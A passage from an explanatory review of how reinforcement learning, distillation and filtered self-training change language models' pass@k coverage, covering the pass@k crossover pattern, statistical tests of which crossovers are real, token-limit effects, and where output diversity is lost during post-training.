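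These results cover only problems where at least one sampled program was correct. ADAP stops only when it succeeds, so it would never stop on a problem it can't solve. A real system needs a limit, and unsolved problems could easily use up much of what ADAP saves on the others.

### How more samples can reverse a comparison

The break-even calculation assumes that training raises the model's chance of solving every problem. If training raises the chance on some problems and lowers it on others, the trained model can do better than the original with few samples and worse with many. The point where the two models' pass@k curves meet is called a crossover.

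Suppose training raises a model's solve rate on one problem from 20 percent to 60 percent and lowers it on another from 2 percent to 0.1 percent.

| Samples | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 30% |
| 4 | 33% | 49% |
| 16 | 62% | 51% |
| 64 | 86% | 53% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern after reinforcement learning in mathematics, code and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested it on the same problems and 821 new ones.

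| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-sample scores kept rising while coverage with 256 samples fell. On the new set, it fell by about 43 problems. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as unpredictable as the original model's helped only a little.

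For code, Yue and colleagues list which problems each model could solve in one stretch of about 50 from LiveCodeBench. The original model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, gaining one problem and losing four. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already find. Distillation did better in their mathematics tests, where a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed ahead of its base model at every sample budget.

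One argument for treating pass@k as a reliable measure for code is that a program can hardly pass all its tests by guesswork. The audits of AlphaCode's programs cast doubt on this, since a larger budget also gives wrong programs more chances to pass. Some of the original model's gains at large budgets could therefore be false positives. But the same pattern appeared on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have stricter tests, so false positives probably don't explain all of the gains.

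### A crossover after filtered fine-tuning

Most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tested the filtered loop instead. In the experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote short programs that transform text, such as names and dates. The model saw two examples of each transformation, and an exact interpreter checked its programs on further examples. After training an initial version, Strozzi ran two rounds of fine-tuning on the model's own successful programs.

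| Tasks | Samples | Initial version | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

With 64 samples, the initial version was ahead by 6 to 15 tasks out of 200 in all four repetitions of the training. The experiment covers one small model and one narrow kind of program. Each round also trained only on that round's data, so later versions could lose the ability to produce earlier solutions.

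The training data became more varied while coverage fell, so a varied training set doesn't guarantee that the model will solve more problems with a large budget. The number of different correct programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05, perhaps partly because the better model had more successes per task and so more chances to produce different programs.

A perfect filter keeps every correct solution and scales up their probabilities equally, but a small training set will often miss the rare ones. If a method makes up 5 percent of a model's correct programs, a random selection of eight will miss it 66 percent of the time. Training on those eight then makes the methods they use more likely, which can make the missing method less likely.

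Coverage did not fall, however, in the ReST-EM experiments on mathematics or in the reinforcement learning stage of AUXSPEC. Strozzi cites earlier work in which much longer reinforcement learning raised pass@k at all sample budgets.

### Which crossovers are real

Many published crossovers rest on very few problems. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent after reinforcement learning, and the paper concludes that training doesn't expand what a model can do. The test had 30 problems, so the drop means the model solved one fewer problem.

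Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, developed a stricter test that requires clear evidence that the trained model is ahead at a smaller budget and behind at a larger one on the same problems. Of nine public models tested with ordinary limits on response length, only one met this standard. It did so narrowly, and no longer met it after a correction for testing several models.

The length limit can also create or hide a crossover, because a response that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. Yang compared two trained models with their base model on 542 code problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the trained models beat the base model with one sample, and Yang found no convincing crossover. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens, both trained models did worse than the base model at every budget up to 64 samples. They ran out of tokens on 61 to 82 percent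 of their responses, compared with half for the base model.

Some crossovers did hold up in a test on 1,060 new mathematics problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models were 7.6 and 11.4 points ahead of their base model with one sample, but about two points behind it with 128. One of them was ProRL, which was trained with the longer reinforcement learning that Strozzi cites. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss.

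The losses came from a small group of problems. For example, the base model solved two problems in 14 of 128 tries each. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Each of the two smaller models had 33 problems that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never solved. The trained models usually finished their reasoning normally on these problems and often returned to the same wrong answer. Without those 33 problems, each trained model stayed ahead at 128 samples.

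Yang also compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on reference solutions, starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. With one sample, reinforcement learning gained 23 points in one run and fine-tuning gained 12. With 4,096 samples, the four models trained by reinforcement learning solved 10 to 17 fewer problems out of 3,000 than the original model, while the fine-tuned model solved 24 more. The evidence for a crossover was statistically clear in only one of the four runs.

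The reference solutions came from outside the model, as did the teacher's reasoning in the distillation that Yue and colleagues tested. Where the solutions come from may therefore matter more for coverage than whether the model is trained with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Nobody has yet run an equally large comparison on code using filtered samples from the model itself.

For such a comparison, adding problems helps more than drawing more samples per problem. In one of Yang's simulations, two designs each used about a million samples. The design with 128 samples for each of 4,000 problems detected a loss 88 percent of the time, compared with only 49 percent for the design with 512 samples for each of 1,000 problems.

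### Where output diversity disappears

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the stage of training at which models lose variety. They compared published versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, on 15 tasks that included code, mathematics and writing. They drew 16 outputs per prompt and used another model's embeddings to measure how much the final answers differed in meaning.

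The Think version learned mainly from the reasoning of two teacher models, and the Instruct version from a wider range of sources. Both then went through direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero versions skipped the first two stages. The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

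| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's large early loss of variety to its narrow set of teacher models. That is plausible, but the Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, so the two aren't independent tests of different data. Making the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning didn't restore the variety.

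Part of the loss of diversity is harmless, since a model that makes fewer mistakes also produces fewer different wrong answers. Among correct answers alone, only 38 percent of the loss remained on the Python exercises in MBPP, but 83 percent remained on a test of following detailed instructions.

This kind of variety is a poor substitute for pass@k, because sixteen answers can differ in wording and approach without including the rare one that solves a hard problem. In the RL-Zero result, reinforcement learning alone removed little variety by this measure, yet Yue and colleagues found lower coverage after the same kind of training.
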